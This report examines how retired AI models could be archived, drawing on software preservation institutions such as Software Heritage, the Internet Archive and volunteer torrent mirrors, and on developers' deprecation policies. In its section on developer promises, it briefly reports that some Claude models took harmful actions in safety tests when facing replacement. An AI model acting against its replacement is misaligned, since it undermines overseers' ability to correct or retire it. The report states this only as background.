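# Software preservation institutions as precedents for archives of AI models

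## What happens to an AI model when it is retired

Software preservation is the practice of keeping computer programs usable after their makers stop supporting them. Libraries, source-code archives, emulation services (which imitate old hardware so that old programs run unchanged) and escrow agents (which hold a supplier's code and release it only under agreed conditions) have long done this for other people's software. AI models are an unusual kind of software, and the companies that build them often withdraw them after a year or two. No institution outside those companies appears to hold the closed models they have withdrawn. A model archive would be an institution, separate from the developer, that keeps retired models for the long term. The older institutions are the obvious source of guidance for building one, but how much of their experience applies depends on what a retired model is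 and what happens to it.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. With the right software, the weights are enough to run the model without the training data. A developer that lost the weights but kept the data and the training method would have to pay to train the model again, and would very likely end up with a somewhat different one.

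Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users send requests over the internet to a service run by the developer or a partner. A company can do both. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it withheld the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced systems (Fortune, 2025).

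The difference between open-weight and closed models matters most when a model is retired. Copies of an open-weight model remain wherever people have saved them. Once the developer of a closed model switches off the service, nobody outside the company can run the model, test it or check old claims about it.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a running list of the company's deprecated and retired models, defines a deprecated model as one that still works but has a recommended replacement and usually a retirement date. Requests to a retired model return an error. OpenAI calls this last stage "shutdown". These terms describe whether customers can use a model, not what happens to its weights. The company can keep, delete or lose the weights, and customers will see the same error in each case.

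### Why developers retire models

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored in a common format that uses two bytes for each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. An archivist would want several copies in several places, but the disks would still cost little.

Running the same model fast enough for conversation requires holding its weights in the working memory of specialised chips, because the computer has to work through the weights, or in many recent designs a selected portion of them, to generate each word or part of a word. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of this type, has 80 gigabytes of such memory, so 2,000 gigabytes of weights would fill 25 of them and leave no room for the users' conversations. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but they would still have to be kept on and ready whether or not anyone sent a request.

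Anthropic gives roughly this reason for retiring models in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Storage costs also grow linearly, but by less per model. Storing one copy each of ten retired models of the size in the example takes 20 terabytes of disk, while keeping one copy of each on standby takes 250 H100s.

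The cost of keeping a retired model available is hard to estimate. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator thezvi divides it into two parts. Engineers have to keep the old model compatible with systems that keep changing, and the company must either run a copy at all times or start one when a request arrives, which is slow and also expensive. He accepts that the cost is real but admits that he doesn't know it even to the nearest order of magnitude, and Anthropic gives no figure. He also points out that a provider could spend less by offering slower and less reliable access. This matters for an archive, because its readers can wait longer than paying customers will.

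Customers move to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. These figures describe Vercel's own customers and may not hold for hospitals or universities. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had an unusually devoted following, from its ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Petitioners fairly objected that ChatGPT had for months switched people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. OpenAI also told users that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's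 *Deprecations* gives reliability and a simpler choice for developers as the reasons for a batch of retirements in April 2026.

These are all reasons to stop serving a model, but none is a reason to delete the 2 terabytes.

### The current lists

The table shows a sample of retirements from the two companies' lists as of the second half of November 2026. Both companies include a date in many of their model names, which gives an approximate starting point.

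| Model | Date in the model's name | End of service | Interval | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | OpenAI |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | Anthropic |
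| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | Anthropic |

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. It announced the end of the GPT-4o versions on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. OpenAI does not explain why this was less than six months; it may not class those versions as generally available, or an exception may have applied. Notice can be even shorter in consumer apps. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT with no deprecation period, as the programmer Willison (2025) recorded. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying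 subscribers within days.

A company can retire a model in stages. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, but software developers could still use it through the API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Retirement dates can also vary, because Amazon and Google run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own dates. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, which implies that OpenAI keeps the weights of at least some models past shutdown.

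Google, by contrast, redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar drawn from the providers' own pages. This keeps businesses' software working. For researchers it is arguably worse than an error message, because an old script still runs but returns results from a different model.

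### What researchers have lost

The best count of the damage comes from medicine. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for articles published since 2022 that mentioned language models or AI in the title or abstract. They used a program built on GPT-4o to extract from the abstracts the name of any existing model that the researchers had applied to a biomedical task. They merged variant spellings, removed names too vague to identify one model ("ChatGPT" or "Claude" alone), and looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common models. That left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, with a paper that used three models counted as three mentions.

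Commercial closed models with a traceable version made up 77.7 percent of the mentions, and open-weight models made up 12.2 percent. The rest were commercial products, such as Microsoft Copilot, whose makers publish no version history. In 41.6 percent of mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years of publication. Only 2.9 percent involved a model that had already been retired, so most of these papers lose their model after publication, at about the time when another team might try to repeat the work. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. For some models, the share of papers published after retirement was much higher. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that.

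The 41.6 percent is a rough figure. Wolfrath and colleagues covered 50 models and worked from abstracts alone, so they missed any model that a paper named only in its main text. Two of the researchers checked the program's output by hand on just 50 papers, where it was right 96.2 percent of the time. The abstract and body of their paper also give different end dates for the search (March or July 2026) and different counts of the abstracts it covered. The study excluded every paper that named only "ChatGPT", and the methods in those papers are the hardest to reconstruct.

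At the time of the study, GPT-4o had no retirement date, so its roughly 1,300 mentions did not count towards the total. OpenAI has since set one. If all those mentions fell within two years of it, the share would rise from 41.6 to about 56 percent. The true figure is somewhat lower, because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the window. The team also used a version of GPT-4o to sort the abstracts, and OpenAI will shut that version down on 14 January 2027. The team ran it through Microsoft's Azure service, which may follow a different timetable, but this first step of the survey will soon be difficult to repeat.

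The survey measures loss of access and cannot show whether any weights have been lost. Losing a model does not make a finding about it false, and a second team can test whether the result holds for a newer model. But that team cannot check whether the published numbers were right. Wolfrath and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers who need long-term reproducibility use open-weight models and deposit the weights alongside the manuscript, though this does not help those studying closed models such as GPT-4.

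Linguists in Prague have tried to preserve text from closed models before the models are retired. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes two collections of machine-written text, one in English and one in Czech, built for comparison with existing collections of human writing. The team gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, had it continue, and kept the human author's own continuation. They did this for 500 English and 676 Czech samples, at two or more settings of randomness, and stored the complete responses. They gave priority to closed models because these can be sampled only while their developers still offer them. Anyone with an open model's weights can generate the text again later, perhaps with less energy.

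They were too late to use the original GPT-3 of 2020, the model that first brought this technology to wide attention, so they used a later substitute. They write that the original "is probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have a copy, but outsiders cannot find out, and a copy they cannot use is no help to them. In the survey of medical papers, 32 of the 63 papers that used GPT-3 appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

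A collection like the Prague one is worth having, but it preserves only the answers to questions people thought to ask in 2024 or 2025, such as how GPT-4 would continue a news report. A historian with a new question in 2050 would need the model itself.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic has made the most extensive commitments. On 4 November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of all models it has publicly released, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The commitment excludes experimental models that are neither released nor put to significant internal use. Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model when it is retired, including a record of an interview in which staff ask the model about its development and any preferences it has about future models.

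Anthropic gives several reasons for archiving the weights of retired models. When a model is retired, users lose a model they value and researchers lose the chance to compare it with newer ones. In safety tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes a gentler retirement process will make this less likely. The reason it considers most speculative is that models might have experiences that matter morally. thezvi quotes Simon Willison, who dismisses talk of model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights. thezvi also reports that other people found Anthropic's steps ludicrous.

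Anthropic wrote that preserving past models leaves it able to make them available again, and that it was exploring ways to do so for selected models, but it did not promise access. The first case was Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that all paying subscribers to Anthropic's chat service could keep using the model, and that others could apply for access through the API, which the company intended to grant liberally. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, after the model said in its retirement interview that it would like to keep sharing its reflections. Staff review the essays before posting them.

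This retirement is generous by ordinary standards, but it is an exception. Anthropic said it was not committing to do the same for every model. It lists six more Claude models that it retired between February and August 2026, and requests to retired models generally fail.

Anthropic's promise has become a little weaker in one respect since 2025 and a little stronger in another. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), first published on 21 January 2026, sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic repeats the commitment but allows for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The exception is hardly surprising, since no company can promise to defy a court. The addition is welcome but weak, because Anthropic names no successor,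 sets aside no money for the purpose and promises only to try.

OpenAI has said much less. When it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a farewell telling the model that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future", as LatestLY reported. This may be true, but it covers only one model, and Altman named neither the historians nor a date. OpenAI's list of retirements gives notice periods and replacements in detail but does not mention what happens to the weights.

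In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user called on the company to publish a clear policy on retired weights and to document each major model before withdrawing it. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o or, failing that, at least to promise publicly not to delete them. 凤凰网 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. It also reported that a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while one asking for the weights under a non-commercial research licence had 472. Most of the people who miss the model probably want to talk to it, and they could not do so if an archive stored it safely but opened it only to a few scholars.

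Google, Meta and xAI appear to have made no public statement about keeping the weights of their retired closed models. This is only weak evidence that they delete them, since a company can keep old models without saying so, and most probably have commercial reasons to do so for a while. Meta's Llama models are different because other people already have their weights. When Anthropic made its commitment, thezvi wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and these three do not seem to have matched it since.

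The most explicit assurance is therefore one company's promise about its own files. thezvi pointed out that this ties the fate of the models to the fate of the firm, which could instead arrange for somebody else to take over the weights if it failed. Even if Anthropic survives, it has not committed to letting outsiders test whether a stored copy is complete and still runs. People can be fairly confident that the weights of Opus 3 survive, because they can still use the model. For the other retired Claude models, the only evidence they have is Anthropic's statement, and for GPT-4 it is a post about a hard drive.

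## How software and digital collections have been lost

Anthropic has promised not to delete its retired weights, but deliberate deletion is only one way digital collections disappear. RIMPA (2026), an Australian association of records managers, lists obsolete file formats, storage failures, accidental deletion, cyber threats and paywalls. Software can also be lost when a company decides to close a service that stores other people's programs, or when a program's owner decides to stop selling it.

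### Hosts that closed

Programmers usually keep source code, the human-readable text of a program, in a repository that records every past version. Many put their repositories on a free public host. Google ran one of the largest, Google Code, from 2006. In March 2015 it announced that it would close the service, and it did so in January 2016. The closure was orderly. Google gave developers tools for moving their projects elsewhere and published a read-only archive of about 1.4 million projects.

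Users of Gitorious, a smaller code host, had about three months to move their projects before it closed. Its competitor GitLab bought it in March 2015 and shut it down around the end of May. Archive Team, a loose group of volunteers who copy websites before they disappear, saved roughly 120,000 repositories.

Bitbucket stayed open but deleted some of the code it hosted. Its owner, the Australian company Atlassian, had let programmers record versions of their code with either Git or Mercurial. In August 2019 Atlassian announced that it would drop Mercurial, which fewer than 1 percent of new users were choosing, and delete the existing Mercurial repositories the following summer. Project owners had to convert or move their repositories themselves. Software Heritage, a source code archive based in France, worked with a small company, Octobus, to copy more than 250,000 public repositories before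 the deletion.

This is probably the most similar of the three cases to the retirement of an AI model. Atlassian was a healthy company and could easily have afforded the disks, but it no longer wanted to pay to support an old system for a shrinking number of users. Outsiders could copy only the public repositories, so if the owner of a private one missed the emails, nobody else could save it. Closed models are like those private repositories in that volunteers can't save them at the last minute.

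### Products that nobody sells any more

In 2023 the Video Game History Foundation, an American charity, measured how many classic games were still on sale, defining a classic game as one released in the United States before 2010. Its researcher Phil Salvador drew 1,500 of these games at random from a large database and checked whether their owners still sold them, excluding second-hand copies. Only 13 percent were available. The share was about 4.5 percent for the Commodore 64, a home computer whose maker went bankrupt in 1994, and only about 12 percent for the PlayStation 2, whose maker, Sony, still sells consoles.

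Collectors and libraries still hold copies of many out-of-print games. The survey measures what a customer can buy, much as the survey of medical papers measured which models a researcher can still use. But those copies exist because publishers sold games on cartridges and discs, and they are selling fewer of these now. Posch (2026), in *The Death Of Physical Media And The Real Challenges To Software Archiving*, notes that Sony will stop making game discs in 2028 and argues that archiving had become much harder long before that. Her example is Adobe's design software, which used to come on a disc that she expects to stay good "practically forever". Adobe then moved its customers to a subscription that needs constant renewal, and she sees nothing there to archive.

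Posch overstates the durability of software on disc, since discs decay and old programs stop running on new computers, but her contrast still holds. An Adobe subscriber at least has a program on a computer, though it stops working when the payments stop. Users of a closed AI model never receive a copy, so a forgotten copy of GPT-4 will not turn up on a user's old computer.

### Attacks and a fire

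In October 2023 a criminal group called Rhysida broke into the computers of the British Library, the national library of the United Kingdom. The group copied about 600 gigabytes of files, encrypted or destroyed many of the library's servers and demanded a ransom. The library refused to pay, and the group published the stolen files. Readers could not search the main catalogue online until 15 January 2024, eleven weeks after the attack, and the library was still restoring some services two years later. Press reports put the expected cost at £6 million to £7 million, about 40 percent of the library's reserves.

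The library reported in its March 2024 review that it had secure copies of all its digital collections. It could not restore them for months because the attackers had wrecked the servers and much of the older software could not run on the new, safer systems. An archive of AI models could fail in the same way if its weights survived but it had no working machine to load them on.

The Internet Archive in San Francisco, which keeps copies of web pages, books and old software, recovered faster. On 9 October 2024 attackers defaced its website, flooded it with traffic and exposed the records of 31 million user accounts. Staff took the services offline to secure them. Within about a week the Wayback Machine, its collection of old web pages, was back online but read-only, and other services followed over the next few weeks. The founder, Brewster Kahle, said the stored collections were safe. The Archive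 does not seem to have published a total cost.

Neither institution lost its holdings, but both cases show why an archive needs a copy that is disconnected from its network. Intruders who can encrypt a library's working servers can also encrypt any backup they can reach from those servers.

South Korea's government lost working files in a fire at its data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. The fire broke out while workers were moving backup batteries away from the servers, partly as a precaution against fire, and it put hundreds of government systems out of action. Many had backups, but G-Drive, where civil servants had stored their working documents since 2018, had none outside the building. About 125,000 officials used it, and it held 858 terabytes. The Ministry of Personnel Management was hit especially hard because it had required its staff to keep all their work there.

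Officials said the system was too large to back up externally. That explanation is hard to accept, because 858 terabytes would fit on 36 hard drives of 24 terabytes each. The same space would hold 429 models with a trillion parameters each, at 2 terabytes per model. Copying files that thousands of people change every day does take more work than buying the drives. A model archive would have an easier job because the weights of a finished model do not change, so it would need to make each copy only once and then check it from time to time.

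### Are open-weight models safe?

The most popular models with public weights are very likely safe, because somebody will have a copy. The rest depend on a few companies that host files for free, as programmers on Google Code once depended on Google.

Geospatial foundation models are general-purpose models trained on satellite images and similar data, which scientists adapt to jobs such as mapping forests. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) rated 89 of them between October 2025 and January 2026. It found no publicly downloadable trained weights for 26. It assessed the other 63 for permanence and classed 61 as open-source releases on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, and one as closed. Only one was fully archived with a DOI, a permanent identifier that can keep leading to a file after the file has moved.

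Young and colleagues counted a model as "fully archived" only if the paper, model and code were all in a permanent archive, along with the training data or a recipe for repeating the training. A team that had deposited only its weights might not have qualified. These are mostly research models with small followings, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for famous language models. Still, only 7 of the 63 came with a public commitment to long-term support, and Young and colleagues point out that a GitHub repository can be deleted, reorganised or abandoned.

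Most large open-weight models are hosted on another site, Hugging Face. It has been the main global platform for sharing them since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models that was under peer review. On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and said the site hosted more than 3 million models. Estrada (2026), writing in Fortune, calculated that the price was about 86 times the site's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. She concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for Hugging Face's central position in open-source AI.

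Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to models from every developer and to let people use it without Nvidia's chips. These promises are welcome, but they concern competition, and Nvidia did not say how long a model would stay on the site or who would take over the files if the company lost interest. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on the blog of the Italian technology company noze, adds that the commitments were made in a blog post and that Hugging Face's software library has the site's address coded in as the default source of models. Users can change that address, but they would need another site that hosts the models.

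Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face. In late October 2026, a Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post. Huang had written the September announcement and was a prominent advocate of open-weight models, so Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported worries that a successor might not share his strategy. The board reinstated him eleven days later. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

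This shows how much of the world's supply of open-weight models now depends on Nvidia's intentions, and how quickly the people behind those intentions can change. It does not suggest that Nvidia plans to delete anything.

### Volunteer copies

Some volunteers already copy models that they expect to disappear, and the simplest place to put the copies is Hugging Face itself. A group account there called *backups* has 15 models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Another account, *Machine Learning Backup*, collects models whose creators have deleted them. Such copies are useful when a developer withdraws something it has released, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it took down the code for its speech generator VibeVoice, citing misuse. Part of that model is among the backups.

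Backup accounts on Hugging Face offer no protection if Hugging Face itself is lost. The people who run one such account ask the company on their page, "please don't delete this org, HF!" They argue that their files should take up no extra space, because Hugging Face's storage system keeps only one copy of identical pieces of data. If that is right, the backup and the original are largely the same bytes on the same disks.

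In 2026, other volunteers turned to BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. Anyone who has the complete file and is online to share it is a seeder. Pirate Face, the site behind *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, makes torrents of models on Hugging Face and says they "can never be taken down". On 20 September 2026, most of the models on its trending list had between one and nine seeders, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte download, had one.

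Having only one seeder hardly matters while a model is still on Hugging Face, because the torrent can also fetch the files from there. Once the original is gone, the model stays available only as long as that person keeps the computer on. The torrent site accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, and its list of about 669,000 eligible models covers just two permissive licences. That is less than a quarter of what Hugging Face hosts, and being listed does not mean that anyone has made a copy.

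Pirate Face does offer a good check on the files. It takes each file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents, from Hugging Face and publishes it. An altered file no longer matches its hash, so a downloader can safely accept a copy from a stranger. The check confirms that a copy is the same as the file on Hugging Face, but it cannot help when no copy is left.

*LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes LibreAGI as a members-only network that tries to deal with the shortage of seeders by giving participants credits for sharing open-weight models. Sharing a model that is down to its last copy earns four times the basic rate. This incentive is sensible because volunteers otherwise tend to keep what is already popular. LibreAGI also publishes a cryptographically signed catalogue so that others could rebuild the network if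 it disappeared. Alvy names two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, and thinks the collection as a whole will survive even if some sites fail.

Having several sites protects a model only if more than one of them holds it, and their collections are most likely to overlap on famous models. Members-only networks rely on a tracker, a server that connects people who want a file with those who have it. Wicht, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers*, point out that this server is a single point of failure and that nobody can verify the uploads members report. When a tracker closes, members also lose the record of what they contributed, so they can't carry their standing into a new community. Wicht and colleagues propose keeping those records on a blockchain, with cryptographic receipts from the people who received the files. This would preserve the reward for sharing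 but wouldn't oblige anyone to share.

A volunteer mirror can guarantee that a file is genuine and can outlast the company that first hosted it, but there is no guarantee that anyone will still be sharing a given model in ten years.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Copies kept in several places may still fall under the same court or government. The Internet Archive has faced copyright lawsuits in the United States, and a court order there could apply to every copy the Archive controls. Lenz & Staehelin's *Launch of Internet Archive Switzerland* describes a sister organisation, an independent foundation under Swiss law that opened in St. Gallen on 5 May 2026. Because the foundation is legally separate, a ruling against the American organisation would not automatically bind it.

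The foundation Internet Archive Switzerland has come closest so far to creating an archive of AI models. According to heise online's *Humanity's Memory*, it is setting up a Gen AI Archive with the University of St. Gallen, led by Professor Damian Borth, to preserve both AI models and their output. The archive could begin with open-weight models, but it would need developers' help to preserve closed ones. That help may be difficult to get, because developers would probably hand over weights only if they were kept from the public for years. The foundation rejects "dark archives", which preserve material without public access, in *Endangered Archives* (2026), though that document describes a separate project for threatened collections.

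The table lists the safeguard needed for each kind of failure. A successor clause is a binding term, agreed in advance, that names who receives a collection if its keeper closes or gives it up. A second data centre under the same management would have saved G-Drive, but it would not have helped the Mercurial users, whose host deleted their files on purpose.

| What goes wrong | Cases | Safeguard |
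|---|---|---|
| The host closes or drops an old format | Google Code, Gitorious, Bitbucket | Independent copies made before the closure, and a successor clause |
| The host changes owner or strategy | Hugging Face (a risk so far, with no known loss) | Independent copies, and hosting terms that bind the buyer |
| The owner stops selling the product | Classic video games, Adobe's disc-based software | A copy placed with a library while the product is still on sale |
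| Intruders encrypt or destroy the servers | British Library, Internet Archive | Offline copies, and clean machines to restore them to |
| Fire destroys the building | South Korea's G-Drive | A copy at another site |
| A court or government acts against the archive | Internet Archive (a risk) | A second jurisdiction, with a legally separate keeper |
| Volunteers stop sharing | Torrent mirrors (a risk) | An institution with a duty, and the money, to keep a minimum number of copies |

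## How Software Heritage collects, identifies and funds source code

Software Heritage, the French archive that copied Mercurial repositories before Bitbucket deleted them, tries to keep the source code and history of every publicly available program. The computer scientists Roberto Di Cosmo and Stefano Zacchiroli began planning it in 2014, and Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science, agreed to host it. When they announced it in June 2016, they were already rescuing hundreds of thousands of projects from Google Code and Gitorious, according to Software Heritage's *Annual Report 2022*. It now has the largest collection of source code ever assembled, so it is the obvious institution for a model archive to imitate. Some of its methods would suit closed models well, but others work only because the code is already public.

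### Finding and copying the code

Software Heritage collects source code in three phases. For each kind of host, a program called a lister finds the projects on that host. A scheduler decides when to visit each project. A loader then copies the project, including all the earlier versions its programmers recorded, and converts everything to a common format. Readers can therefore browse a project's history without the version-control system that originally recorded it.

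A new kind of host needs a new lister and often a new loader. Software Heritage has used money from the Sloan Foundation, an American charity that funds science, to pay outside firms to write some of them. Octobus, its partner in the Bitbucket rescue, worked on SourceForge, one of the oldest public hosts. Castalia Solutions worked on Maven, a system for distributing Java packages. At the end of 2025, the main Maven collection was still not in regular production.

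Users can ask Software Heritage to copy a particular project immediately, or propose an entire code-hosting site. These proposals had led to complete copies of more than 200 sites, according to Software Heritage's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Software Heritage does not ask programmers for permission before copying their code, because the sites already make it public.

Repeat visits are important because programmers can rewrite a project's public history. Researchers at Télécom Paris found more than 8.7 million alterations that destroyed earlier content in more than 1.2 million public Git repositories, according to Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025*. Some were harmless, but others changed a licence retroactively or removed passwords and similar secrets. Software Heritage often still has the original versions.

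Software Heritage also acquires code in two slower ways. Partners such as HAL, the French open repository for research, send in source code with a description of it. Software Heritage has also had a written procedure since 2019 for acquiring landmark old programs, many of which were never online. Both ways work only if someone who has the code chooses to hand it over.

### One copy of each file

When a loader finds a file, it computes the file's hash, the same kind of short string that Pirate Face publishes for checking downloads. If the archive already has a file with that hash, it stores only a reference to the existing copy. This saves a lot of space because programmers often reuse one another's files, and the text of a common licence can appear unchanged in very many projects.

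Software Heritage also hashes directories, saved versions of a project, and snapshots. To hash a directory, it hashes a list of the names and hashes of everything inside. To hash a saved version, it hashes a short record containing the top directory's hash, the previous version's hash, the author, the date and the programmer's note. A snapshot is a record of all the branches of a project on one visit.

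Computer scientists call this a Merkle structure. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) describes the whole archive as a single graph of this kind. If two projects contain an identical directory, both point to the same node in the graph.

To see how the hashes work together, suppose a directory contains two one-line files, new.txt, which contains "new file", and test.txt, which contains "version 2". A student downloads a copy from a stranger, who has changed the 2 to a 1. The table gives the first seven of the forty characters in each hash, and anyone can reproduce the hashes with Git.

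| Item | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| new.txt | fa49b07 | fa49b07 |
| test.txt | 1f7a7a4 | 83baae6 |
| The list that represents the directory | new.txt fa49b07, test.txt 1f7a7a4 | new.txt fa49b07, test.txt 83baae6 |
| Hash of the directory | 0155eb4 | Does not match |

To detect the change, the student needs only the directory's original hash from a source she trusts. She hashes the two files, makes the list, hashes the list and finds that the result differs from the original. If she also has the original list, she can see that test.txt changed. Changing one byte also changes the hash of every saved version that contains the directory, and of every later version, because each includes the hash of the one before. A single forty-character hash is therefore enough to check a project with thousands of files and twenty years of history.

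Software Heritage puts a short prefix in front of the hash to make a SWHID, or SoftWare Hash IDentifier. The SWHID of the original directory is `swh:1:dir:0155eb4229851634a0f03eb265b69f5a2d56f341`, where 1 is the version of the scheme and "dir" stands for directory. SWHIDs became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in April 2025. Anyone who has a file can compute its SWHID, so the identifier needs no register, unlike a DOI, which stops working if nobody maintains the register that connects it to a file.

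A longer form of the identifier records where the code came from. In *Software Heritage*, a talk at UNESCO, Di Cosmo (2026) used one to point to lines 19 to 46 of a file in CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London. It gives the file's hash, followed by the project's web address, the visit on which Software Heritage found the file, the version and the file's location within the project. A reader can check the hash against the file, but has to trust Software Heritage about the web address.

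SWHIDs use SHA-1, an old hash function that Git also traditionally uses. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Accidental matches remain extremely unlikely, so SHA-1 still reliably detects damaged files. A forger who prepares two files with the same hash in advance is a greater danger, so a new archive should use a stronger function.

### Size and growth

At the end of 2025, Software Heritage held about 27 billion distinct files from 421 million projects, totaling about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Software Heritage (2026) reported 28 billion files in March 2026, so the figure of 56 billion in Di Cosmo's letter at the front of the activity report is probably a mistake. According to Inria (2026), the number of files rose by 145 percent between 2021 and 2026, and the number of projects by 152 percent.

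Public code may be growing faster than that. Di Cosmo fitted a trend to roughly three decades of data ending around 2020 and found that the number of new files rose by about 40 percent a year. If that had continued, a complete archive would have grown more than fivefold in five years, but Software Heritage grew about two and a half times. Either the growth of public code has slowed or the archive is falling behind. It seems more likely that the archive is falling behind, because Software Heritage is still working to collect code faster and to add large package collections.

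### Who runs it and who pays

Software Heritage is not yet an independent organisation. According to its report *The next chapter* (2025), Inria launched it, and the Inria Foundation has housed it since 2018 as a sheltered foundation, a French arrangement in which one foundation manages money on behalf of another. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which certifies open projects that serve public purposes, lists Inria and its foundation as the owners of Software Heritage.

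UNESCO has been a partner since April 2017 and renewed the agreement on 28 January 2026. The two sides plan a five-year programme to turn the idea of code as a public good into policy. UNESCO's support probably makes it easier for other countries to treat the archive as a shared institution, but Inria's announcement of the renewal does not mention any UNESCO funding.

The archive has about 20 staff and 25 sponsors. CNRS, France's largest public research organisation, joined as a platinum sponsor at €100,000 a year. The French national fund for open science gave €450,000 for 2020 to 2023, according to Ouvrir la Science's *Research Data Alliance and Software Heritage supported by SCOSS* (2024). Software Heritage (2023) also asked libraries to pledge an annual donation for three years. Some sponsors also contribute equipment. CEA-List, a French technology institute, installed dedicated infrastructure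 on its own premises (CEA-List, *Software Heritage, preserving software source code*).

The activity report does not give Software Heritage's annual budget. The Inria Foundation's accounts for 2019, attached to KPMG's *Rapport du commissaire aux comptes sur les comptes annuels* (2020), show that the money reserved for Software Heritage rose from €66,029 to €303,636 that year. This was the unspent balance, so it is a poor guide to what the archive costs to run. Twenty employees at an assumed €70,000 each, including employer's contributions, would cost €1.4 million a year before any spending on computers. On that assumption, the CNRS contribution pays for one or two people.

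Much of the other money is for particular projects. The Sloan Foundation gave $575,000 in 2025, which its *Inria Fondation* (2025) describes as funding for tools that help universities track the software their researchers write. This work may also improve the archive, but the grant does not guarantee that anyone will pay for storage a decade later. Di Cosmo said in January 2026 that the archive would need ten times the resources for its next stage, in which it could automatically take over when a major code host or package registry fails.

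Zacchiroli (2022), in *Un accès indépendant au bien commun logiciel*, described a dilemma in funding Software Heritage. He wanted the archive to be more independent by relying less on money from outside its region, and appealed to French technology companies, but he also thought that a variety of funders would help it survive. Its newest top-level sponsor, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, adds variety but does not reduce its reliance on outside money. The institute also develops AI models, so it may have its own uses for a well-organised collection of code.

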